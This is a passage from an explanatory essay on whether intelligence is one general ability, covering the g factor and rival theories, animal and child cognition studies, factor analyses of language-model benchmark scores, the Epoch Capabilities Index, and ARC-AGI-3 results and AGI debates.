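| Vocabulary and shapes | 6,400 and 3,600 | 2,304 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and shapes | 4,900 and 3,600 | 1,764 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 |

These are exactly the correlations that Spearman's model predicts. The loadings reappear too. A person's total score across all 10,000 processes has a correlation of 0.8 with the vocabulary test, 0.7 with arithmetic and 0.6 with shapes. A statistician who knew only the test scores would find a *g* factor and could use it to make good predictions, but it would be a total across these processes and would not correspond to any part of the mind.

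On this view the correlations are a by-product of how people build tests. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that they would disappear if each test measured only one process. Nobody seems able to make such a test, since even a vocabulary question requires reading, attention and memory. The paper says researchers have largely ignored Thomson's theory but that it is "not easily dismissed".

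Purely random selection is probably too simple, because some processes matter in nearly every test. Burkart and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between *g* and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In the process overlap theory that Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, most tests need a few general control processes, such as working memory and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to words, shapes or numbers. The control processes act as a bottleneck, so someone who keeps losing track of a puzzle will fail it however good they are at picturing shapes. In this theory, *g* is still a result of the overlap between tests and not an ability in its own right.

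In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), Han van der Maas, Conor Dolan and colleagues proposed another account of intelligence that doesn't require a general ability. They suggested that abilities start out unrelated and then help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning lets her work out the meanings of more words. They called this mutualism, a term biologists use for relationships in which species benefit each other.

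A simple version has two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning. Each ends up at the level it would have reached alone, plus half the final level of the other. A child who would have reached 6 in both ends up at 12 in both, since 6 plus half of 12 is 12. Another child, who would have reached 9 in vocabulary and 6 in reasoning, ends up at 16 and 14. Her reasoning is two points better than the first child's only because her stronger vocabulary helped it more. If the levels the two abilities would have reached alone vary independently and by equal amounts across children, the final scores have a correlation of 0.8.

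Test scores from a single day can't show which of these accounts is right. Following the same children for years could help, because mutualism predicts that a child who gains in vocabulary will then improve faster in reasoning. A fixed general ability wouldn't produce that effect by itself.

Many psychologists now use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme, which draws heavily on John Carroll's analysis of more than 460 sets of test data. It has many narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top. Two of the broad abilities are fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the ability to use what one already knows. Raymond Cattell thought people use fluid intelligence to acquire crystallised intelligence, which would explain why vocabulary is so closely related to *g* even though it depends on knowledge. Some researchers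 think fluid intelligence and *g* are the same thing.

The scheme describes how scores group together, and psychologists can accept it without agreeing on why the scores group that way. Thomson's bonds would also produce layers if verbal tests tended to share more processes with each other than with tests of shapes.

### Specialised systems and a shared network

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argue that the human mind contains many systems that each evolved for a particular problem. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the other side. They need to turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break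 the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right.

In a second version of the puzzle, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic seems to be the same. Cosmides and Tooby explain this by a system that evolved to catch cheats. Critics reply that people have to find who is breaking a rule in this version but test whether a rule is true in the first, so the two may differ in more than subject matter.

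Specialised systems also have a practical advantage, because evolved shortcuts narrow down the options. A general reasoner has to decide which of countless facts matter and which of countless actions to consider, and it may have only a moment to do so. Even learning can be specialised. An animal that has been sick readily learns to avoid a taste that came before the sickness, but not a sound. A learner without this bias might need to get sick many more times to discover that the food was to blame.

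A mind made up only of abilities that evolved for specific tasks should be unable to do algebra, which nobody needed until recently. Burkart and colleagues think that people first handle such tasks with general abilities, then practise until the skill becomes automatic. They call a skill learned this way a secondary module, and one supplied by evolution a primary module. Both are fast and effortless, so speed alone doesn't show that a skill is innate. A strong chess player, for example, recognises a threat as quickly as most people recognise a face, but she learned to do so through practice.

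Specialized mental systems also don't explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Burkart and colleagues cite a finding that general intelligence predicts performance even on the kinds of reasoning problems our ancestors faced. This counts against the view that each such problem has its own system, though the systems could still share resources, or all work less well when a brain is in poor health.

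In his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*, the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner instead proposed seven intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and bodily, and he later added an eighth for understanding nature. He relied partly on cases of brain damage that destroys one ability and spares others, and partly on prodigies who excel in a single field. His theory fits these cases well, but it doesn't fit well with the correlations between scores on different mental tests. In 2006 Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. Scores on the tests of language, logic and space were correlated, as they usually are, while scores for music and bodily skill were much less closely related to the rest. Gardner objects to judging his theory by such tests, but without them it is hard to say what would count against it.

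Brain scans provide the main evidence that different tasks draw on something shared. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, found that some regions in the frontal and parietal lobes become more active when people do very different kinds of difficult tasks. In a 2010 study of eighty patients, he and his colleagues found that patients with more damage to these regions had lost more fluid intelligence. Damage elsewhere didn't have this effect.

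Duncan's network doesn't explain everything that *g* covers. Knowing the meaning of a word takes little effort, yet vocabulary tests load highly on *g*. Musser's examples of people who lost language but not mathematics also suggest that much of what the tests measure depends on other parts of the brain. Burkart and colleagues describe *g* as a property of the whole system, not of particular regions. A shared network would also fit process overlap theory, because the control processes could happen there. Finding such a network therefore doesn't settle whether there is one general ability, since many tests could need the same few control processes and still need many others.

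### General ability in animals

If *g* depended on language or schooling, other animals shouldn't have it. Researchers look for it in animals the same way they do in people, by giving many members of one species a set of different tests.

Mice are the most studied. A common set of five tests measures how well a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid an unpleasant stimulus, find its way through a maze, tell smells apart and find a platform hidden under water. According to Burkart and colleagues, mice that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, and a general factor usually explains 30–40% of the variance in scores. In one experiment with 26 mice, those with higher general scores were also better at simple deduction, working out what a new item meant by ruling out the items they already knew.

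A bold or energetic mouse might do better at everything without being cleverer. To check this, Louis Matzel and colleagues took 21 further measurements from 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip and reactions to stress. General scores were related to how much the mice explored, but not to fear or fitness. Drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more but didn't improve their scores.

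Burkart and colleagues conclude that general intelligence probably isn't unique to humans. They consider the evidence strong for rodents and more mixed for apes, and say that small samples limit almost all of it. In the studies they review, a general factor appeared in samples of 30 rhesus macaques, 22 cotton-top tamarins and 11 bowerbirds. Carroll's scheme of human abilities rests on data from many thousands of people.

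Three years later, in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between pairs of tests given to animals. The average correlation was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They called this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

The two reviews disagree less about the data than it seems. Most animal studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance. Even if six tests are uncorrelated, the best total captures at least 17%, because a single test already does. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the share for *k* tests is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. With six tests and Poirier and colleagues' average of 0.185, that comes to 32%, well within the range Burkart and colleagues report for mice.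 For ten tests to reach 40%, as a set of human tests might, the average correlation has to be 0.33. So similar percentages in mice and people can come from correlations of quite different strength.

Low correlations could also result from imprecise tests. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* combined 44 studies of 25 species and found that an animal's scores were only weakly consistent from one occasion or version of a task to the next, with average repeatability between 0.15 and 0.28. If two tests each have a repeatability of 0.25, the expected correlation between their scores is at most 0.25, even if both measure exactly the same ability. An average correlation of 0.185 could therefore reflect a strong general ability measured imprecisely. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* makes the same point about earlier studies, which couldn't show whether low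 correlations reflected separate abilities or imprecise measurement.

Results can also depend on which tests researchers choose. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* describes 31 pheasants that each did nine tasks. The researchers analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and only 14 gave a statistically significant general factor. If they had run just one of those 14 sets, they would have found a general factor that explained 28–35% of the variance, much like the positive results in other species.

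Even a reliable factor may reflect something specific. Many animal tests mainly require learning that a certain colour, place or smell means food. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* raises the possibility that this kind of learning produces the general factor. That would be an extreme case of Thomson's overlap, in which all the tests use the same process because the researchers didn't include tests of other processes.

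Newer studies have tested more species but have not removed these doubts. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a general factor in pigeons and says that most birds tested have given similar results, though the results for song sparrows required two factors. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a hierarchy of abilities in dogs, with a common factor at the top, but calls this factor "only a statistical construct" until other evidence supports it.

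### Differences within a group

Even if later studies confirm that *g* explains 40% of the variance in mice, as it does in people, that wouldn't show that mice and people have the same kind of intelligence, because *g* describes how the members of a group differ from one another, not what they have in common. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* says that *g* is a feature of the population and doesn't measure how general any one agent is.

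If a thousand pocket calculators ran more slowly as their batteries went flat, those with fresh batteries would do better in timed tests of adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. A single factor would explain nearly all the variance in scores, yet every calculator would be extremely narrow. If a thousand exact copies of one well-educated woman all got the same scores, there would be no correlations and no *g*, although each copy could do everything the original could.

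For the same reason, *g* has little bearing on Deutsch's claim that people who differ widely in IQ can all understand the same things. Likewise, a factor analysis of AI models describes differences among the models in the sample. The paper on generality proposes measuring each agent separately, by whether it can do all kinds of tasks up to some level of difficulty. By this measure, an agent that solves every easy problem but no hard ones is more general than one that solves the same number of problems, some easy and some hard, but all of one type.

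Researchers can include different species in the analysis by treating each one as an individual. Burkart and colleagues write the resulting factor as a capital *G*. In a study of 62 primate species, Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception and getting at hidden food. Species with many reports of one tended to have many reports of the others, and *G* explained 65% of the variance. *G* was also higher in species with larger brains.

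*G* could still arise without any general ability. Suppose one species has a system for using tools, a second also has one for deception, and a third has both plus one for learning from others. The species with more systems would do better overall, and the scores would correlate. More systems might need a larger brain, so this could also explain the link with brain size, though Burkart and colleagues think it wouldn't.

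Tests on individual animals from several species have given less support to *G*. *A Modular Mind?* used data from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues describe the results as inconsistent with a general factor, and suggest that the species were too similar for *G* to stand out from the noise in individual scores.

Some critics object to the whole approach. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues replied to the 2017 review in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017), calling general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch make much the same objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017). Thomson's arithmetic supports them on this point. Burkart and colleagues accept that a factor needs outside evidence before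 anyone treats it as an ability, and the mouse experiments on deduction and fear provide such evidence.

### Apes and small children

Giving species the same tasks and seeing where each does better is a more direct way to compare them. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) did this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but would not start school for several years.

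Each participant spent three to five hours on sixteen tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach something. Six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze, or watching a person solve a problem and then solving it the same way. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on both. They weren't:

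| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Following a reward as cups move | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23 | 74 | 38 |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved special social skills for taking part in a culture. Children use these skills to learn language, counting and everything else that adults around them know. They argue that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the abilities that set people apart from apes.

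The tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, where the chimpanzees were far ahead and each participant had only one attempt. Without it, the children's average rises to about 73% and the chimpanzees' falls slightly to 67%. The children did better on all three of the other tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow for another explanation, that people may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's intentions. But the six-point gap on physical tasks is still much smaller than the gap of nearly forty points on social tasks.

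A fairer objection is that humans ran all the tests, so the apes had to learn from and communicate with another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies that used some of these tasks gave similar results when apes watched other apes. They also found that the apes were bolder than the children in the test setting, so shyness doesn't explain the apes' low social scores.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues later used most of the same data to look at differences within each species. They needed two factors to describe the chimpanzees and three to describe the children, with no single general factor in either. Since hundreds of studies have found *g* in people, its absence here may be due more to the tasks than to the children. William Hopkins and colleagues then gave thirteen of the tasks, slightly modified, to another 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor, which stayed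 stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. But one standard way of presenting the factors, which redistributes the variance to make separate abilities stand out, made the general factor seem to vanish.

None of these disagreements affects the comparison between the species, which doesn't rely on *g*. The children and chimpanzees had different ability profiles, with nearly equal scores on physical tasks and very different scores on social ones. But a profile at one age is a poor guide to what a mind can eventually learn. Ten years later, most of those children could presumably do long division and read a map, while the chimpanzees could do neither.

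## Whether AI systems have one general ability

Psychologists find *g* by giving many people the same tests. Researchers have now done the same with language models, using benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks for comparing models. Models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in programming, law and general knowledge. These correlations are stronger than in people, and several ordinary causes could explain them.

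### Factor analyses of language models

An early analysis found three abilities instead of one. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. They found that three factors explained 82% of the variance in scores, and interpreted these as comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next word). The factors were correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51.

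Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. If every score depended on a single ability, they should have been better or worse at both. But 29 models are very few for this kind of analysis, and the three factors fitted the scores rather poorly.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied many more models and found a strong general factor. They compared 591 models from the public site Hugging Face on twelve tests chosen to represent four of the broad abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme. The four abilities didn't separate as expected. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, and a weaker factor linked the tests of knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

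Two papers from 2026 report even higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance among 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed the 19 models with scores on each of five well-known benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variance.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
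|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66%, and a weaker one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90% |

These percentages depend heavily on which tests the researchers used. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. None tests whether a model can find its way around a building or remember what happened last week. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between the early studies partly to the choice of tests, and argues that a set of tests has to cover most of the relevant abilities before its factors mean much. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

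### Why the scores rise together

The simplest cause of a general factor is time. If you tested children aged five to fifteen, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary, because both increase with age. Language models have likewise improved at all kinds of tasks over time. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of his benchmarks. When he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. That is still a strong general factor, so time can't be the whole explanation.

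Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the number of parameters also correlated with general ability at 0.54, so it would explain about 29% of the variance in a simple linear regression. The biggest gains came below ten billion parameters. Krakauer's correction for time doesn't remove this effect, because companies release small and large models on the same day. But a larger network could do better at everything by holding more separate skills, without having a single general ability.

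Developers also train models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a subject that the internet covers well will be easy for most of them. Many of the models on Hugging Face are also altered copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names. Two models derived from the same one can still share most of their parameters, so 591 models are weaker evidence than 591 unrelated people would be.

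Models differ from people here partly because their abilities were measured more reliably. Longer tests give more consistent scores, and half of the models' tests had more than 500 questions. If two tests are equally reliable, the correlation between their scores is the correlation between the underlying abilities multiplied by the reliability. Ilić and Gignac put the median reliability at 0.97 for the models' tests and at 0.75 to 0.80 for human tests in practice. Correcting for this raises the average correlation from about 0.47 to about 0.61 for people, but only from 0.73 to 0.75 for the models.

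Their tests were also nearly all verbal or mathematical. In people, scores on different verbal tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, and the same correction raises that to about 0.74. The models' general factor may therefore be no stronger than one measured in people with verbal tests alone.

None of the tests clearly required a model to solve a new kind of problem, so Ilić and Gignac didn't call their factor intelligence. They thought it might mainly reflect achievement, meaning what a model has learnt.

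### Whether models are becoming more specialised

Krakauer argues that the general factor has begun to break up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next group, and 64% among those released from September 2024. By then developers were training reasoning models.

The last figure rests on only four models. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the first component has to explain at least a third of the variance even if there is no pattern. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When he added the new models to the old ones instead of analysing them separately, the first component's share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

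After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as evidence of specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But this method would produce nearly the same result with or without specialisation, because the general factor here is close to a plain average of the five scores. When a model's average is subtracted from each of its scores, the remainders add up to zero, and five quantities that always add up to zero and vary by equal amounts have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

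The three positive correlations are more informative, because arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs correlate positively. Competition mathematics correlated with difficult science questions, and school mathematics correlated with programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. No benchmark works for long, since early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The index links old and new benchmarks through the models that took both. Its basic formula is:

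score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that made the formula match 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, as closely as possible.

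The published scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the formula determines the other models' scores.

The formula assumes that models differ along a single dimension, so a model with a higher *C* than another should score higher on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues say that this is "of course not the case", but they chose the simplest version to see how well it would work.

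The index can't prove the assumption, because the method gives every model a number whether or not the assumption is true. Suppose one model scores 90% in mathematics and 30% on questions about images, and another has the opposite scores. If the two benchmarks are equally difficult, both models will get the same index, and the formula will predict about 60% for each model on both benchmarks, which hides their opposite strengths. A specialised model can also get a low index despite being excellent in its own field.

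The errors in the predictions are a test of the assumption. On benchmarks with more than forty results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variance on average, which is impressive for one number per model. But some of the errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark. On a benchmark with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

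Even perfect predictions would show only that the scores rise and fall together. Thomson's independent processes can also produce that pattern, so the predictions wouldn't show that models have one general ability.

The method fails if we try to put people on the same scale. GPQA is a set of science questions written for people with doctorates. Skilled people from other fields got only about a third of them right, even with access to the web, and language models now get over 90%. In other tests, people can easily do things that the same models can't, so a single number can't show how people compare with models on both kinds of test.

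### One ability or many separate investments

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension in the data behind the index. The first component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark counted towards it. The second was only borderline significant. Models with high scores on it were good at long tasks such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, so the author named it "Claudiness".

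The article then describes two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

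Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic focused on programming, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if one improvement spread to everything. Epoch AI regards the spending as the stronger evidence, but neither point is conclusive. Training on one industry's tasks might still improve performance in others.

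A better test would use an unusual kind of task that the models weren't trained on. If models have one underlying general ability, those with the most of it should do best. This is difficult to test because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

The contingent world is close to Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many tools. Very broad AI is still possible in that world. A company with enough money and data could keep adding abilities until no important one was missing, but each ability would make the next only slightly easier to add.

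### Uneven profiles

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapted the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme into ten abilities worth ten points each, with tests for each one. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
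|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but couldn't form a lasting memory of a conversation. This is consistent with the strong general factor, which describes only how models differ from one another. If all 591 of Ilić and Gignac's models had also taken a memory test and failed it, the general factor wouldn't have changed.

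The total depends on how we combine the parts. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in an ordinary average, strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, one zero would reduce GPT-5's total to zero.

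Being unable to form lasting memories doesn't seem enough to rule out general intelligence. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, yet he scored above average on IQ tests. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence. But memory does matter to Hassabis's claim, which is about what a system could learn with unlimited time. Extra time won't help a system that forgets each day's lessons unless it has somewhere to keep notes and can use them. Molaison would have needed the same.

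The scores also depend on which abilities count. LeCun has long contrasted AI systems' abilities with text and in the physical world, pointing out in his talks that language models could pass the bar exam before any robot could clear a dinner table, and that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they are measuring the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensory and motor ability half of its score for generality. A system with full marks in everything except movement and touch could therefore count as a complete AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but get only half the generality score in the LAPITHS paper.

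Excluding the body is reasonable, because paralysis doesn't make a person less intelligent. But this exclusion doesn't fully answer LeCun, who is mainly concerned with understanding the physical world. A paralyzed person can still predict that a cup will fall if pushed off a table.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores are weak evidence about the best current models, though the pattern in those scores may still hold. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, says that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI. He thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and to make real breakthroughs. In the same article, LeCun says that intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, not by accumulated knowledge.

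### From 0.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system copes with something new. The player enters an unfamiliar game on a grid without instructions. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things out, then reach the goal without wasting too many moves. People can solve all of the games.

When the test came out in March 2026, AI systems could hardly play. The best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. In early September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7%.

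In April, people outscored language models by more than 99 percentage points on a test designed to reveal what models lack. Half a year later, GPT-6 Astra had closed most of that gap. The April gap was therefore no evidence that people have a kind of intelligence that language models will always lack. The later result doesn't prove that the earlier models had the ability all along, because GPT-6 Astra is a different model with different training.

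GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. To play a game, a model needs a program, called a harness, that shows it the grid and carries out its moves. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and so gives the fairer comparison. The 99.9% came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, which affect what information remains available to the model during a long game.

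The trained model was the same both times, so the difference of 37 points must come from how the model and the program around it worked together. The most likely explanation is memory. A player who forgets what a button did ten moves ago will press it again, and wasted moves lower the score. People play with their memories intact, so testing a model without a good way to keep track of the game may be like testing a person who has amnesia.

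The Next Web credited the harness instead, in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), but this is too simple because the harness couldn't play the games without the model. How much the harness contributed still matters, and researchers could test this by giving a weaker model the same help. If the weaker model also scored close to 100%, the added features would probably explain most of the result. If it still played badly, they would be more like the mathematician's notebook, which is useful only to someone who knows what to write in it.

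The answer depends partly on whether memory features count as part of the mind. With the standard harness alone, the model still fell well short of people at these games, but with OpenAI's memory features it didn't. If the model and those features are treated as one system, as most people would treat a person and her memory, this test gives no reason to put that system in a different class from people.

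One test can't establish more than that. OpenAI says its model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation says it isn't claiming the model is an AGI. The foundation keeps the games in its official test private, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. By Chollet's definition, a high score after that much practice would show less intelligence than the same score without it.

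### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Early in 2026, before ARC-AGI-3 came out, four researchers argued in *Nature* that machines already had general intelligence. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, summarised the argument and published readers' replies.

Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that there is no exact threshold, but think clear cases are enough, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They argue that current models do more than we would ask of a person before calling that person generally intelligent.

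They also answer several objections. Models don't set their own goals, but an Oracle of Delphi that gave correct answers only when asked would still be intelligent. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one year. Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio.

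Daniel Story replied that the last answer changes the definition. Human minds can control a body, so an alien that couldn't might be intelligent without being able to do what humans can. Chen and colleagues could rely on the word "almost", but then they need to say how much a system may lack. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 completely lacked one of ten abilities and was weak in several more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the models scored in 2025 fail if the standard is a well-educated adult, because they have to match the adult's whole profile.

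Will Conner raised a more basic problem with the oracle. A generally intelligent system may have to form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them flexibly. An oracle that answers every question correctly may be intelligent, but its answers don't show that it is generally intelligent. Deutsch would agree, since he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations.

The chess comparison is correct about skill, but by Chollet's definition the player who learns faster is more intelligent. Elisa Freschi similarly objected that children recognise a pattern from a few examples, while a model relies on large amounts of data.

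The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging machines by behaviour at all. A large enough lookup table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. We infer that other people are intelligent, he argued, partly because we know they are made like us. A quick glance is enough to identify fruit in a shop, but not if you know somebody has been filling shops with convincing imitations. Maudlin is right that the origin of an answer can be relevant evidence. But his further claim, that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being impossibly large, assumes the very point in dispute, that the models are unintelligent.

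Chen and colleagues also assume that people have general intelligence, and say that Turing would have done the same. They set aside the view that nobody has it because they considered it too far from most discussion of AI, although LeCun had publicly defended it only weeks before. Kenny Easwaran questioned the claim about Turing, noting that Turing had a precise idea of universal computation but may never have applied it to intelligence. Easwaran added that if intelligence means acting well in many situations, speed is part of it, so a universal machine that imitates a clever one very slowly could be much less intelligent.

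### Measuring generality separately

A total score mixes how much a system can do with how widely its abilities are spread. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should measure generality instead of asking whether models are intelligent. They note that models with higher scores on ARC puzzles don't consistently do better when people compare different models' answers to everyday requests.

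Their method builds on the earlier proposal to ask whether an agent can do all kinds of tasks up to some level of difficulty. It starts by plotting the share of tasks that a system solves at each level. The area under this curve is its capability. The next step is to calculate how widely its successes are spread over the levels of difficulty, and generality is 1 divided by that spread. Three imaginary systems show how it works:

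| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.11 |
| Half of the tasks at each level up to 20 | 10 | 18.3 | 0.05 |
| Every task up to difficulty 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

The first two systems have equal capability, and the measure correctly rates the one without gaps as more general. But it also rates the third as more than thirty times as general as the first, although the first can do everything the third can and much more. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing systems of equal capability.

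Researchers also have to decide which tasks are difficult. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources a task requires, but people and models find different tasks hard. If researchers rank tasks by how hard people find them, a model that answers doctoral science questions but fails at simple games will look erratic. Most people will look erratic if researchers instead rank the same tasks by how hard that model finds them.

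## Whether minds that do the same things work the same way

Two people can work out that 25 × 98 is 2,450 in different ways, one by long multiplication and the other by subtracting 50 from 2,500. An examiner who sees only their answers can't tell the methods apart. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the 1980s that a theory of how people think has to aim for strong equivalence, because many different programs could produce the same answers.

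Pylyshyn thought timing could help show which method a system uses. Suppose one device multiplies by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. Multiplying by 900 takes the first device about ten times as long as multiplying by 90, but gives the second only one more digit to handle. An observer could therefore tell them apart by timing them, without opening either. Mistakes are evidence too, since someone who forgets to carry will often be off by exactly ten.

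### Eliasmith on Turing machines

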